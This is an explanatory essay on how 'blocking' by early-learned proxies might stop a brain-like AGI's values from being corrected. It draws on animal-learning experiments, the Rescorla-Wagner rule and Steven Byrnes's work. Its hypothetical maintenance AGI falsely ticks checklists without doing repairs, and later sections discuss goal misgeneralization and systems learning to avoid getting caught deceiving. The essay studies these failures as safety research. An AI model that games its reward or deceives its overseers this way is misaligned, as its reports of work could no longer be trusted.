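# Blocking by early-learned proxies as a risk for correcting a brain-like AGI's values

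## How a brain-like AGI would learn what to value

Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that would learn and choose by methods similar to the human brain's and could figure things out and get things done about as flexibly as people can. The term comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher who has written a long online series on the subject. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, his announcement of the 2026 revision, he describes the safe use of such a system as an open technical problem. Much of the problem is how designers could get the system to want what they intend, and how they could change what it wants if the first attempt went wrong.

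One obstacle to correcting a brain-like AGI's values may resemble blocking, an effect known from animal psychology. An animal that has learned that a light predicts food can fail to learn about a tone added later, because the light already predicts the food. Byrnes suggests in one short paragraph that a brain-like AGI's values would show a related "Finders Keepers" tendency, in which the first good predictor of reward keeps its place. If so, a system that began by valuing a crude stand-in for what its designers wanted might keep valuing it even after coming to understand what they actually wanted. How likely this is depends on how such a system would come to value anything.

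### Built-in drives, and the code that would replace them

Byrnes divides the brain into parts that learn from scratch and parts that don't. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, revised in January 2026, he assigns more than 90 percent of the human brain's volume to a "Learning Subsystem" that includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its adjustable connections start out random, so its outputs become useful to the animal only through experience. He calls the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, the "Steering Subsystem". It holds the reflexes and drives that evolution built in, and it sends the Learning Subsystem signals that shape what it learns. In his simplified example, a human brainstem sends out reward for gaining social status and a squirrel's sends out reward for burying nuts, so two broadly similar learning systems end up with very different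 skills and desires.

The steering part has to work without abstract concepts. For example, mice have an inborn circuit that makes them run when a dark shape expands in the upper part of their view, since such a shape is often a bird coming down. That circuit needs its own crude visual processing. The mouse's visual cortex may well learn to represent expanding dark shapes, but the genome doesn't fix in advance which neurons will do so, so evolution could not wire those neurons to the running circuit. The same problem arises in people with concepts such as money, exam grades and soy sauce. Built-in circuitry can respond to sugar on the tongue, but responding to "honest work" requires some further mechanism that connects the circuitry to whichever neurons come to represent honest work.

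Programmers would write the steering part of a brain-like AGI themselves, and could put anything they liked in what Byrnes calls the "reward function slot" of its source code. This code outputs the reward signal, which indicates how well things are going and trains the system's values. Byrnes expects programmers to choose drives that no animal has ever had, such as a drive to increase a particular bank balance. He thinks that drive would work for a while, then fail badly once the system was competent enough to borrow the money or break into the bank's website. He also lists a drive to do whatever the human supervisor wants, but warns that no one knows how to implement it.

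No one has built a brain-like AGI, and the theory of the brain behind it is disputed. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, a sympathetic review, calls the theory far from validated in its details but cites some support for it. Fei Chen and colleagues reported in 2023 that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. If the rest of the brain learns from scratch, this is roughly where one would expect to find evolution's detailed instructions. Byrnes lists Steven Pinker and most other evolutionary psychologists among those who would reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. Their objection matters less for an AGI than for people, since programmers could build a machine that learns from scratch even if humans do not.

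Byrnes also holds that such a machine and today's language models belong to ["profoundly different algorithm classes"]. He thinks language models get their abilities overwhelmingly from imitating human writing, and he does not accept a chatbot's common-sense obedience as evidence about a system that learns what to want from reward. Asterisk reports that many AI researchers think a large enough language model would not need continual learning or an explicit world-model in its design. If they are right, the difference matters much less, and Byrnes's model of the brain is of little use for AI safety.

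### How a thought gets its score

The learning part of a brain-like AGI would build a world-model, a learned picture of how the world works, made up of concepts. It would do this mostly by predicting its own sensory input and correcting the errors, which takes no reward. Byrnes uses the word "thought" for whatever set of concepts is active at a given moment, so that a plan, a memory and a perception all count as thoughts. Choosing what to do then comes down to keeping some thoughts and dropping others:

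1. The learning part produces a thought, such as "I'll go and get my sweater". Current sensory input and the world-model limit which thoughts are possible.
2. A bank of learned predictors, which Byrnes calls Thought Assessors, takes the active concepts as input. Each one predicts a different signal from the steering part, such as a sweet taste or goosebumps, and he supposes that a brain has hundreds or thousands of them. One predicts how good the thought is overall. This is the value function, and it scores a thought or plan by the reward it has come to expect from it.
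3. The steering part returns a verdict. Where it has evidence of its own, from pain or warmth for example, it can override the value function's score. Where it has none, it passes the score through unchanged.
4. A good verdict keeps the thought active, so that it can guide action and lead to further thoughts. A bad verdict clears it away and another thought takes its place.
5. The verdict also goes back to the value function as training. Any gap between the two is a prediction error, the reward received minus the reward predicted, and the value function changes so as to make the gap smaller next time.

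Byrnes illustrates the loop with the example of fetching a sweater. He spends thirty seconds on the stairs, still cold, while his brainstem receives no signal that anything good is happening. Only the value function's score keeps him climbing. Once the sweater is on, warmth supplies an override, which trains the score. He does not need many trips to learn this, because the concept of getting the sweater is active both on the stairs and when he gets warm, so a single update can change the score at both moments.

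The pass-through in step 3 limits how the system's values can be changed. While a thought stays the same and the steering part returns the value function's own score, there is no prediction error and nothing changes, so new information about what is good has to come from an override. Scores can also shift when one thought gives way to another, since the later score then serves as the target for the earlier one. In standard reinforcement learning, the value function estimates the sum of all future rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. Byrnes thinks the brain's version is closer to a prediction of the next override, but he doubts that this difference affects the big picture.

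The current value function scores each plan, even when the world-model contains better information. Byrnes, for example, has never taken cocaine. He is confident that it would produce very intense feelings, but the thought of taking it leaves him more or less unmoved. Reading papers on how the drug works has not changed that, though one dose might. By his account, the value function learns to score something highly mainly through direct experience, and knowing that it would be rewarding is not enough.

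### What gets the credit

When reward differs from expectation, credit assignment determines which concepts gain or lose value. Byrnes's first approximation is that whatever thought is active at the time gets the credit. He thinks a learning algorithm of this type does this by default, since the active concepts are the value function's inputs and the update adjusts how much those inputs count. He gives the example of his first bite of a cake called prinsesstårta. The cake tasted much better than his value function had predicted, and the concept of himself eating prinsesstårta was active, so that concept gained value. From then on, plans that led to the cake looked attractive too.

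The process involves no judgement about causes. Someone who unexpectedly wins a prize may come to feel better about hard work, or about the lucky underwear they happened to be wearing.

One of the limits Byrnes adds concerns timing. Suppose a man is walking and thinking about last night's television when somebody punches him in the back. If his brain updated instantly, thinking about the programme would come to predict back pain. Byrnes believes the brain mostly avoids this by moving attention to the pain before updating, though a trace of the false association may remain. Nausea works on a longer timescale, putting an animal off what it tasted a few hours earlier. Byrnes's explanation is that taste neurons stay flagged for several hours after they fire, and that the flagged neurons get the credit instead of the currently active ones.

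Credit assignment can also have a built-in bias. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that comes before a shock, and to feel sick at a taste that comes before vomiting, but they do not easily learn the reverse pairings. Byrnes suggests that the predictor for nausea may receive input from the brain's taste areas but not from its hearing areas. A predictor cannot assign credit to a signal it does not receive. The programmers of a brain-like AGI would presumably also choose which parts of the world-model feed the value function, and could in principle keep some concepts from gaining value by leaving them out. They would first have to find those concepts among millions of unlabelled entries.

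### A system can value only the concepts it has

Value therefore attaches to learned concepts. Byrnes points out that a person can like football because "football" is a concept in their world-model, and that nobody can like a pattern they have never conceived of. A person might find such a pattern rewarding if they came across it, but until then they cannot want it or plan to bring it about.

A concept gains value only if the system has already formed it and it is active when a better-than-expected reward arrives. The designers' understanding of what they want does not help, because it is in their world-models and not in the machine's. It also does not help much if the system merely comes to understand the idea later. Byrnes describes high-functioning sociopaths who could correctly answer quiz questions about honour and justice but were not moved by either.

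A world-model learns simple patterns first, then patterns among those patterns, so simple concepts will tend to form before subtle ones. A simple concept that happens to correlate with reward could therefore gain value before the AGI has learned the concept its designers care about. Byrnes supplies the premises, but the conclusion about early proxies is inferred from them.

Because prediction alone can build a world-model, programmers could try to avoid blocking by withholding all reward until the system had a mature understanding of its job. A complete delay is unlikely, though, if Byrnes is right that a brain-like AGI would need a curiosity drive early in training, and perhaps a drive to attend to human language and activity, to learn enough to be useful. Programmers could still switch on these general drives first and add the reward for particular tasks later. An early proxy is therefore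 most dangerous when a system learns its job and its world-model at the same time, as a child does.

### The checklist and the work

In a hypothetical example, not one of Byrnes's, a brain-like AGI does maintenance jobs in a building. A human overseer inspects each job and presses a button if the work is done. The reward code gives a reward of 1 for a button press and 0 otherwise. Each job has a checklist, and the system ticks off the items as it works.

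The system learns the concept "the checklist is ticked" within days, because it amounts to a row of marks on a page. It needs months of experience to learn "the work is done", which depends on what the job was for and whether the repair will hold, and looks different for a boiler than for a door. "The work is done" is the intended concept, the one the designers want the system to value. "The checklist is ticked" is a proxy concept, meaning a different concept that goes along with reward during training but may later stop matching the intended one. In the early jobs the two always match, because the tasks are so simple that honestly ticking every item means finishing the work.

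On the first job, the value function predicts a reward of 0 and the actual reward is 1, so the prediction error is 1. The concept "the checklist is ticked" is active at that moment, so it gains value. Other active concepts, such as the overseer pressing the button, would share the credit, but this example leaves them out. If each update closes half of the remaining gap between predicted and actual reward, the value of a ticked checklist is 0.5 after one job, 0.75 after two and above 0.99 after seven. Plans that lead to a ticked checklist now score well, so the system pursues them.

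The overseer has made no mistake. Every reward was for work that was really done, and the reward code does not refer to checklists. The system also behaves faultlessly, so watching it would reveal no problem. However, it does not yet value finished work, because its world-model does not contain that concept. When the concept forms months later, it becomes active alongside the ticked checklist every time the overseer presses the button, but by then the value function already predicts the reward almost exactly.

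## What blocking is and why error-driven learning produces it

In the late 1960s Leon Kamin, a psychologist at McMaster University, put rats in much the same position as the maintenance system. The rats first learned that one cue predicted an electric shock, and were later given a second cue that always came with the first. They learned almost nothing about the second cue, an effect Kamin called blocking.

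### Kamin's rats

Kamin (1967), in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, first trained hungry rats to press a bar for food until each pressed at a steady rate. He then presented a three-minute cue four times in each daily session and followed it immediately with a half-second shock, regardless of what the rat was doing. The cue was white noise, an overhead light in the otherwise dark chamber, or both together.

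Rats that expect a shock press less, so Kamin used pressing to measure what they had learned. His suppression ratio is B / (A + B), where B is the number of presses during the cue and A is the number in the three minutes before it. A rat that presses 40 times before the cue and 40 times during it scores .50, which means the cue has no effect. If it presses only 10 times during the cue, it scores .20, and if it stops altogether, it scores 0.

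Every training trial ended in a shock. Kamin then tested the rats by presenting the light alone, without a shock. The table gives the median ratio on the first of these tests for groups of 8 to 20 rats. The last two rows come from a companion paper, Kamin's *"Attention-like" Processes in Classical Conditioning*.

| Training before the test | Median ratio to the light alone |
|---|---|
| 8 trials with noise and light | .05 |
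| 16 trials with noise, then 8 with noise and light | .45 |
| 8 trials with noise and light, then 16 with noise | .25 |
| 24 trials with noise, none with light | .44 |
| 4 trials with noise, then 8 with noise and light | .26 |
| 16 trials with noise, then 24 with noise and light | .45 |

Rats trained on both cues from the start almost stopped pressing when the light came on. Rats that had already learned about the noise kept pressing about as much as rats seeing the light for the first time. Both of these groups scored slightly below .50 because any new light disturbs a rat a little. Tripling the number of trials with both cues did not weaken blocking, but cutting the earlier noise training from sixteen trials to four made it only partial. Blocking also occurred with the cues reversed, when earlier training with the light blocked learning about the noise.

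The groups in the first two rows had the same eight pairings of light and shock, but only one came to fear the light. Pairing alone therefore cannot explain these results, contrary to the usual account of conditioning at the time, which held that a neutral cue gained its effect by occurring together with the outcome. Extra shocks or extra noise trials don't explain them either, because the group in the third row had the same 24 trials as the blocked group in a different order and still learned about the light. Kamin attributed its score of .25, rather than .05, to the four days between its last trial with the light and the test.

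Kamin's data showed that the rats noticed the light, which ruled out his first guess that the noise held their attention too completely. Among 153 rats trained on the noise, the median ratio rose from .02 to .15 on the first trial with the light added, so the light had briefly made them less afraid. They could also learn about the light when it signaled something new. After one trial with the noise and light but no shock, one group's ratio rose to .31 on the next such trial. The ratio stayed at .02 in a group that had the same experience with the noise alone.

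A more sensitive test showed that blocked rats had learned a little about the light. Kamin gave them four more trials pairing the light with the shock, and they learned faster than rats that had never seen the light, with median ratios of .28 and .38. Rats that had received the noise and light together only once did as well as rats that had received them together eight times. All the measurable learning had therefore happened on the first trial with both cues, when the rats seemed less sure that the shock would come. Kamin concluded that an outcome must surprise the animal before a cue can become associated with it. Consistent with this, a much stronger shock during the trials with both cues largely removed the blocking. He called blocking robust and easy to reproduce, though some later researchers have had trouble reproducing it in rats.

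### Turning surprise into a rule

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule that states Kamin's idea as arithmetic. On each trial, every cue that is present changes as follows:

ΔVᵢ = αᵢ (λ − ΣV)

- Vᵢ is the strength with which cue i predicts the outcome, and ΔVᵢ is the change in that strength on one trial.
- αᵢ is the cue's learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for more noticeable cues. The original rule multiplies it by a second rate that depends on the outcome.
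- λ is the greatest total strength the outcome can support. It is larger for a stronger shock or a bigger reward, and it is 0 when no outcome occurs.
- ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present, so it is the animal's total prediction.

The part in brackets is the prediction error. The same error updates the association between each cue present and the shock, and Nasser, Calu and colleagues (2017), in *The Dopamine Prediction Error*, call it a "summed-error term". If each cue instead had its own error, λ − Vᵢ, the light would start with an error of λ however well the noise predicted the shock. The light's association with the shock would then grow at full speed, and there would be no blocking.

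For example, if λ is 1 and the noise and the light each have a learning rate of 0.2, the noise reaches a strength of 0.97 after sixteen trials alone. When the light is added, the total prediction is still 0.97, so the error is only 0.03. The two cues share the remaining error equally, so the light can never rise above about 0.014, no matter how many trials follow. Without the earlier noise training, the first error is 1, and each cue reaches a strength of 0.49 after eight trials together. With four noise trials first, the light reaches 0.20 after the same eight trials together.

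These strengths put the groups in the same order as Kamin's test did. They cannot be compared numerically with his ratios, because the rule does not specify how much a given strength should suppress pressing. The rule also leaves the strength of absent cues unchanged, which fits the results of two further groups in Kamin's experiments. Both began with four noise trials. One group then heard the noise twelve times without a shock before training with both cues, and it learned about the light almost normally. The other heard the noise without a shock only after that training, and its learning about the light remained blocked. In both groups, the unshocked noise trials caused extinction, the decline of a learned response when its cue is presented without the outcome. Extinction reduced blocking only when it came before the light was introduced, because it restored the prediction error needed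 for learning about the light.

Another of Kamin's results fits the rule less well. He gave rats sixteen trials pairing the noise with a shock. In sixteen more, he alternated between the noise and light together with a shock and the noise alone without one. Only the light now signaled whether a shock would come, but the rats showed no sign of having learned about it. Rats given the alternating trials from the start did learn, with a median ratio of .13 to the light. With the learning rates used above, each noise without a shock would lower the total prediction and leave an error on the next trial, and the light's contribution to the prediction would climb past 0.4. A lower learning rate for trials without a shock would reduce the mismatch. Still, the experiment suggests that an established predictor can continue to block learning about a better one for some time after it has become unreliable.

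### When two cues compete from the start

Blocking requires one cue to be trained before the other. In a related effect called overshadowing, first reported by Ivan Pavlov, two cues are trained together from the beginning and most of the learning goes to the stronger one. Kamin produced overshadowing by pairing his light with a quieter noise of 50 decibels instead of the usual 80. After eight trials with both, rats scored .03 when tested with the light and .42 when tested with the noise. The quiet noise worked well as a cue when he trained rats on it alone.

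The Rescorla-Wagner rule produces overshadowing because the cues divide a fixed total in proportion to their learning rates. If the light has a rate of 0.4 and the noise 0.05, and both start at zero, the light ends with eight ninths of λ and the noise with one ninth. Kamin thought overshadowing and blocking might share one mechanism. In rats trained on single cues, fear of the light was complete by the fifth trial, before the quiet noise had much effect. So when he trained rats on the light and noise together, the light could have become a good predictor first and blocked the noise from then on.

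A weak cue can also block a strong one if the weak cue is learned first. Kamin found that rats trained on the quiet noise before the light was added had a median suppression ratio of .21 to the light, against .06 for rats trained in the opposite order. The block was only partial, perhaps because the rats had not fully learned to fear the quiet noise when the light was added. For a brain-like AGI, this means an early proxy would not have to be more noticeable than the intended concept to interfere with learning that concept.

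Withholding reward until a system understands its job could prevent blocking at the outset but still allow overshadowing. If the system had the concepts "the checklist is ticked" and "the work is done" before its first reward, neither would already predict reward, so neither could block the other at that point. But a row of ticks may still be more noticeable than finished work, and could overshadow it from the first job onwards.

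### The same error in reinforcement learning

The Rescorla-Wagner rule treats each trial as a single event. Reinforcement learning usually has to deal with rewards that arrive some time after the cues and actions that lead to them. Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed, handles this by calculating an error at every step:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(t+1) − V(t)

Here rₜ is the reward received between step t and the next, and V(t) is the system's prediction at step t of all the reward still to come. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The error δₜ is positive when things turn out better than predicted, either because a reward arrived or because the outlook improved. A light that reliably precedes food gains value from the food, and an earlier event that reliably precedes the light can then gain value from the light.

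Suppose the prediction is a weighted sum over the active cues or concepts. Temporal-difference learning then changes each one's weight by its learning rate times δₜ. At the last step before a final reward, nothing remains to be predicted afterward, so V(t+1) is 0 and the error is the reward minus the summed prediction. This is the Rescorla-Wagner error again, and it leads to blocking for the same reason. If a concept learned early already predicts the reward, the weight of a concept that later becomes active alongside it barely changes.

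Error-driven learning produces blocking only if the old cue's value carries over to situations that also contain the new cue. A simple program that stored a separate value for each complete situation in a table would not show blocking. "Noise with light" would be a new entry with a value of zero, and the program would learn its value from scratch, whatever value it had stored for the noise. In Byrnes's value function, the old cue's value does carry over, because the inputs are the active concepts and a familiar concept keeps its influence when it appears in a new thought. A neural network trained to reduce the prediction error would also barely change once the error was close to zero, even though its prediction is not a simple sum.

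### Dopamine neurons in monkeys

The main evidence that brains calculate such an error comes from midbrain neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* (Schultz, 2010) reports that 75 to 80 percent of these neurons fire a short burst when an animal receives food or drink it did not expect. They do not respond to a fully predicted reward, and they fire less than usual when a predicted reward fails to arrive. A signal that carries reward minus prediction would show this pattern.

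In most experiments, however, a cue paired with reward is also paired with a prediction error, at least early in training. The blocking design separates reward from prediction error. Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz (2001), in *Dopamine responses comply with basic assumptions of formal learning theory*, used it to train two macaque monkeys. In the first phase, juice followed picture A but not picture B. In the second, a new cue X appeared with A and a new cue Y appeared with B, and juice followed both pairs. X and Y were therefore paired with juice about equally often, but only the juice that followed B and Y was unexpected.

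When the experimenters later presented X and Y each alone, the monkeys licked in anticipation of juice after Y and hardly at all after X. The median licking time in the two seconds after the cue appeared was 323 milliseconds for Y and 0 for X. Recordings of the monkeys' eye movements showed that they looked at X, so they had not simply overlooked it.

The neurons showed a similar difference. Of 85 dopamine neurons tested, 39 responded to Y but not to X, 16 responded to both, 30 responded to neither, and none responded to X alone. Thirteen of those 16 had also responded to B before it was ever paired with juice, so Waelti and colleagues suspected that these neurons were reacting to X's general similarity to rewarded pictures.

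Responses at the moment of reward test the error account more directly. Early in the second phase, 19 of 38 neurons fired when juice followed B and Y, compared with 9 when it followed A and X. In the final tests, leaving out the juice reduced firing in 30 of the 85 neurons after Y but in only one after X, as if no reward had been expected after X. When the experimenters unexpectedly gave juice after X, all three neurons tested responded.

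The two sets of results agree closely, but they come from only two animals, and they show that learning and dopamine responses are correlated, not that one causes the other. According to Nasser and colleagues, such evidence was largely correlational until researchers could switch dopamine neurons on and off at precise moments.

### Testing the rival explanations in crickets

A shared prediction error is only one possible explanation for blocking. According to attention theories, animals learn to ignore cues that add no information. According to the retrieval theory, or comparator hypothesis, the animal learns that the added cue goes with the outcome but responds weakly to it because the first cue has a stronger association. This matters for correction because, if the retrieval theory is right, the blocked value already exists, and weakening the first cue's association might be enough for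 that value to affect behavior. The evidence is mixed. Kamin extinguished fear of the first cue, a noise, and still found no response to the added light, but Nasser and colleagues cite cases in which extensive extinction restored the response to the blocked cue.

Terao and Mizunami (2017), in *Roles of dopamine neurons in mediating the prediction error in aversive learning*, looked for a form of blocking that needs only one cue. They first showed ordinary blocking in crickets. Crickets that had learned to associate a visual pattern with salt water, which they avoid, did not learn about an odour later presented with that pattern. Crickets that had received the pattern and salt water separately did learn about the odour.

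The experimenters then injected another group with flupentixol, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, and paired an odour with salt water six times. The drug prevents crickets from learning to avoid the odour. The next day, after the drug had worn off, the experimenters paired the same odour with salt water twice. Two pairings are normally enough, but these crickets still did not learn. A control group that had received the drug, but with the odour and salt water presented separately, learned normally the next day.

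Terao and Mizunami call this result "auto-blocking", because the odour seems to have blocked learning about itself. In their model, the drug stops the odour from gaining control over behaviour but does not stop the cricket's brain from learning to predict salt water. By the second day that prediction is complete, so there is no error left to learn from. Competition between cues cannot explain the result, since there was only one cue.

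*Application of a Prediction Error Theory to Pavlovian Conditioning in an Insect* (Mizunami, Terao and Alvarez, 2018) describes a further test, in which thirsty crickets received water as a reward. A single trial with the added cue was enough to produce blocking. This counts against attention theories, because an animal would need at least one such trial to discover that the new cue was redundant. Kamin's rats learned a little on that first trial, so the result may not carry over to mammals.

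The argument from auto-blocking depends on the drug affecting one set of connections and sparing another, which is an assumption of the model. Mizunami and colleagues concede that the retrieval theory could also explain the result if the crickets had formed a hidden memory under the drug, though the team's earlier experiments suggest that no such memory forms. They consider the Rescorla-Wagner rule the best account of reward learning in crickets, but do not think the dispute is settled for animals in general.

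## The argument that an early proxy keeps the intended concept from gaining value

Byrnes makes his "Finders Keepers" suggestion in a list of notes on how credit assignment works. He writes that once the brain can predict a signal accurately, the error goes away, so the brain stops assigning credit in those situations. The first good predictive model it finds therefore "gets to stick around by default", even if other models would predict equally well. He adds that a better model still displaces the first one, and he links the idea to blocking only tentatively.

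Byrnes does not go on to discuss proxies or correction, and he writes about whole predictive models, whereas the worry about an early proxy concerns the values of single concepts. His other work covers some of what is missing. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem*, revised in January 2026, he points out that early in training no concept in the world-model will match the reward well. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he considers an AGI that deliberately stops its own desires from changing. Which desires it locks in depends on which it acquired earlier, and that may depend on its training environment or even a random seed. He considers this path-dependence a minor danger, partly because it applies mainly when an AGI deliberately locks in its desires. Blocking would make the order of learning matter without any deliberate act by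 the AGI, while its values were still open to change.

### The premises

The full argument is a reconstruction. It combines Byrnes's account of credit assignment with the Rescorla-Wagner rule:

1. One shared prediction error trains the values of all the concepts that are active at a given moment.
2. The system learns the proxy concept first, and the proxy comes to predict the reward fully.
3. When the intended concept forms, it is active only when the proxy is active too.
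4. The reward stays the same as before.

If all four hold, there is almost no prediction error left when the intended concept appears, so that concept gains almost no value.

Byrnes holds that values change in response to a prediction error, but the assumption that the concepts' values add up to a single prediction comes from the Rescorla-Wagner rule. His picture of the world-model suggests that simple concepts form before subtle ones, but he does not claim that an early proxy would predict reward fully, or that the intended concept would appear only alongside it. His qualification about better models does not help the intended concept here, because as long as the proxy predicts every reward, the intended concept can at best equal it. The intended concept could do better only in disagreement cases, where the two concepts imply different rewards.

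For blocking to last, the two concepts must become active together, not just both be active when the reward arrives. Suppose the maintenance system notices that a repair is finished and only afterwards thinks about the checklist. Through temporal-difference learning, "the work is done" would then gain value from the later thought, and the checklist could not block this because it would not yet be active. If "the work is done" is still active when the overseer presses the button, the two values together predict too much reward, and both fall. With a learning rate of 0.2 and no discounting of later rewards, the checklist's value would drop below 0.03 within about thirty jobs, and "the work is done" would hold nearly all the value.

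Blocking still occurs if the system keeps the ticked checklist in mind throughout the job. This is plausible if its goal is a ticked checklist, just as Byrnes keeps the sweater in mind while he climbs the stairs. But it is an assumption about what the system is thinking, and the learning rule does not guarantee it.

### How much the order matters

In the simplest case, the two concepts are always active together once both exist. Each has a learning rate of 0.2, and every approved job brings a reward of 1. While only the proxy exists, each approved job closes a fifth of the gap between predicted and actual reward, so after 20 jobs the value of a ticked checklist is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 0.99. If "the work is done" forms at that point, the remaining error is only about 0.012. Both concepts then receive the same updates, so they split that error equally, and the intended concept ends with a value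 of about 0.006.

After only three early jobs, the checklist's value is 0.49 and the error is 0.51. The two concepts then split that error over many further jobs in which both are active. The checklist's value settles at 0.74 and the intended concept's at 0.26, as shown in the table.

| Jobs before both concepts are active | Value of "the checklist is ticked" | Value of "the work is done" |
|---|---|---|
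| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 with the checklist alone | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 10 with the checklist alone | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 20 with the checklist alone | 0.994 | 0.006 |
| 20 with finished work alone | 0.006 | 0.994 |

After n early jobs with the checklist alone, the intended concept ends with a value of ½ × 0.8ⁿ, so each additional early job lowers its final value by a fifth. A more noticeable intended concept would gain only slightly more. With a learning rate of 0.6, it would gain three quarters of the value left after 20 early jobs, but still end below 0.01.

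Further training of the same kind does not help the intended concept catch up with the proxy either. If two concepts have equal learning rates and are always active together, their values change by the same amount, so the difference stays fixed. This is true even if the reward fluctuates from job to job, because the fluctuations move both values equally.

Forgetting could shrink the difference between the two values. Engineers often train neural networks with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If each job shrank both values by 0.1 percent, and prediction errors kept restoring their total, the difference would halve about every 700 jobs, and the checklist and finished work would drift towards equal shares of the total. Nobody knows whether a brain-like AGI's values would fade in this way, so the argument also depends on the assumption that they mostly would not.

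The last row of the table shows that the rule does not inherently favour proxies. A system that learned to value finished work before it saw a checklist would gain almost no desire for ticked checklists. Blocking would then protect the intended concept against any later concept that predicted the same reward equally well. The designers might try to arrange this by leaving checklists out of the early jobs, but the system would still need to understand finished work before the rewards began. Otherwise, some other simple sign of success, such as the overseer's nod or the silence of a repaired boiler, could become the proxy instead.

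### Identical in training, different afterwards

In every row of the table, the two values add up to about 1. A plan for an ordinary job leads to both finished work and a ticked checklist, so it scores about 1 however a system divides value between the two concepts. All five systems therefore choose the same plans and receive the same rewards, so watching them work cannot reveal how each one divides value between the concepts. In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes writes more generally that many value functions agree with the same history of rewards but differ in new situations. He considers this especially severe for an AGI, because an AGI is useful largely for thinking of plans that nobody has tried, and its value function is most likely to misjudge those plans.

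The systems differ when a plan leads to a ticked checklist without a repair, or a repair without a checklist. Suppose a system discovers that it can tick every item without doing the repair. If it had 20 early jobs with the checklist alone, that plan scores 0.994, while a repair at a site with no checklist scores 0.006. If those early jobs had the repair alone, the two scores are swapped.

Partial blocking can leave the system honest on some jobs and dishonest on others. Suppose that when it compares plans, the system subtracts 0.1 for the effort of a real repair, so doing the repair and then ticking the checklist scores 0.9. The system with 20 early checklist jobs scores false ticking at 0.994, so it skips the repair. The system with three such jobs scores false ticking at only 0.74, so it does the repair. But if a harder repair takes 0.3 of effort, honest work scores 0.7 and this system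 also ticks the boxes falsely. In this example, the system does the work only when the value it places on finished work exceeds the effort.

Researchers have found a similar split in trained agents that competently pursue an unintended goal in new situations, which they call goal misgeneralization. In experiments from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), agents performed well on levels where the true goal and a proxy goal called for the same behaviour. On levels where the goals differed, agents that did badly by the true goal did well by the proxy, although training had never rewarded the proxy as such. This shows that an agent can stay capable while pursuing an unintended goal, but it does not show that blocking was the cause.

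Brown and Young (2026) test the effect of order more directly in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained simple agents to find an object in a maze, such as a red cross, for a reward of 1. Twelve agents had one stage of training, and another 96 had a second stage, usually with a different object as the goal. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which it reached first, using 276 pairs of objects and 100 mazes per pair. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object, fitted separately for each agent, correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 percent of the pairs not used in the fitting.

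Features of the first goal kept some of their value after the second stage, even when the second goal lacked them. When the two goals shared a feature, the second goal's new feature gained much less value than it otherwise would have. For example, training on red crosses first should reduce how much value diamonds gain from later training on red diamonds, a setup close to Kamin's design. Switching the order of the stages could also change an agent's final preferences considerably.

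These results make order effects in artificial agents more credible, but the agents are far simpler than a brain-like AGI. They could see colour and shape from the start, whereas "the work is done" is a concept that forms late. The results may also have explanations other than shared prediction error. Brown and Young note that their findings fit earlier work on networks that become less able to learn as training continues, and on an effect called gradient starvation.

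Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, studied that effect in networks trained to classify examples. When a network learns one useful feature faster than the others, it soon classifies the examples correctly from that feature alone. Those examples then produce little further training signal, so the network fails to learn the remaining features. In a small demonstration, the team shifted the data points slightly so that a straight line could just separate two classes. The network then learned to use only horizontal position, although it had used vertical position before the shift. Longer training did not help, nor did several standard remedies, including weight decay.

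Gradient starvation resembles overshadowing more than blocking, because both features are available from the beginning, but it shows that features can compete for a shared training signal even when value is not a simple sum. It also gives a reason to doubt that forgetting would undo an early proxy's advantage, at least where the proxy is easier to learn than the intended concept.

### When the proxy predicts reward better

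So far, the overseer has rewarded only finished work. Now suppose the overseer makes mistakes. In 90 percent of jobs, the work is done, the checklist is ticked and the overseer presses the button. In 5 percent, the checklist is ticked but the work is not done, and the overseer presses the button anyway. In the last 5 percent, the work is done but an item is unticked, and the overseer withholds the reward.

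In this case even a system that starts with the right values loses them. The mistaken approvals bring more reward than the system predicted, which raises the value of a ticked checklist, while the mistaken refusals bring less, which lowers the value of finished work. If finished work starts with a value of 1 and a ticked checklist with 0, and the learning rates are 0.2, the value of finished work shrinks by an average of 1 percent per job, to 0.37 after 100 jobs and about 0.05 after 300. The checklist gains the value that finished work loses. Because the checklist predicts the reward perfectly in this case, training ends with the same values whichever concept the system learned first.

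This is the other half of Byrnes's remark, in which a better model displaces the first one. From the outside it can look like blocking, because the system ends up valuing a proxy in both cases. Byrnes's example in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* combines the two problems. The designers want a system to value "don't be misleading", but it may learn "don't get caught being misleading" instead. He doubts that the honest version is simpler, since both require a model of what the other person believes. He is also "pretty sure" that the system would learn the unwanted version first, because it relates directly to people's behavior, such as getting annoyed when they notice a deception.

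Teaching the honest version earlier may not be enough, because a deception that nobody notices brings no penalty. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes argues that overseers cannot catch every violation of a rule. Their rewards therefore consistently reinforce following the rule except when the system can get away with breaking it, but only inconsistently reinforce always following it. He expects the system's motivation to shift over time to the version with the exception.

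He also considers the hope that a learning system would prefer the simpler rule. He replies that such a preference could break a tie in the complete absence of evidence, but the system will have learned from experience that undetected violations lead to reward. The same reply applies to the order in which concepts are learned. An early start decides between concepts that predict reward equally well. It can also slow the learning of a better predictor, but it does not prevent that learning indefinitely.

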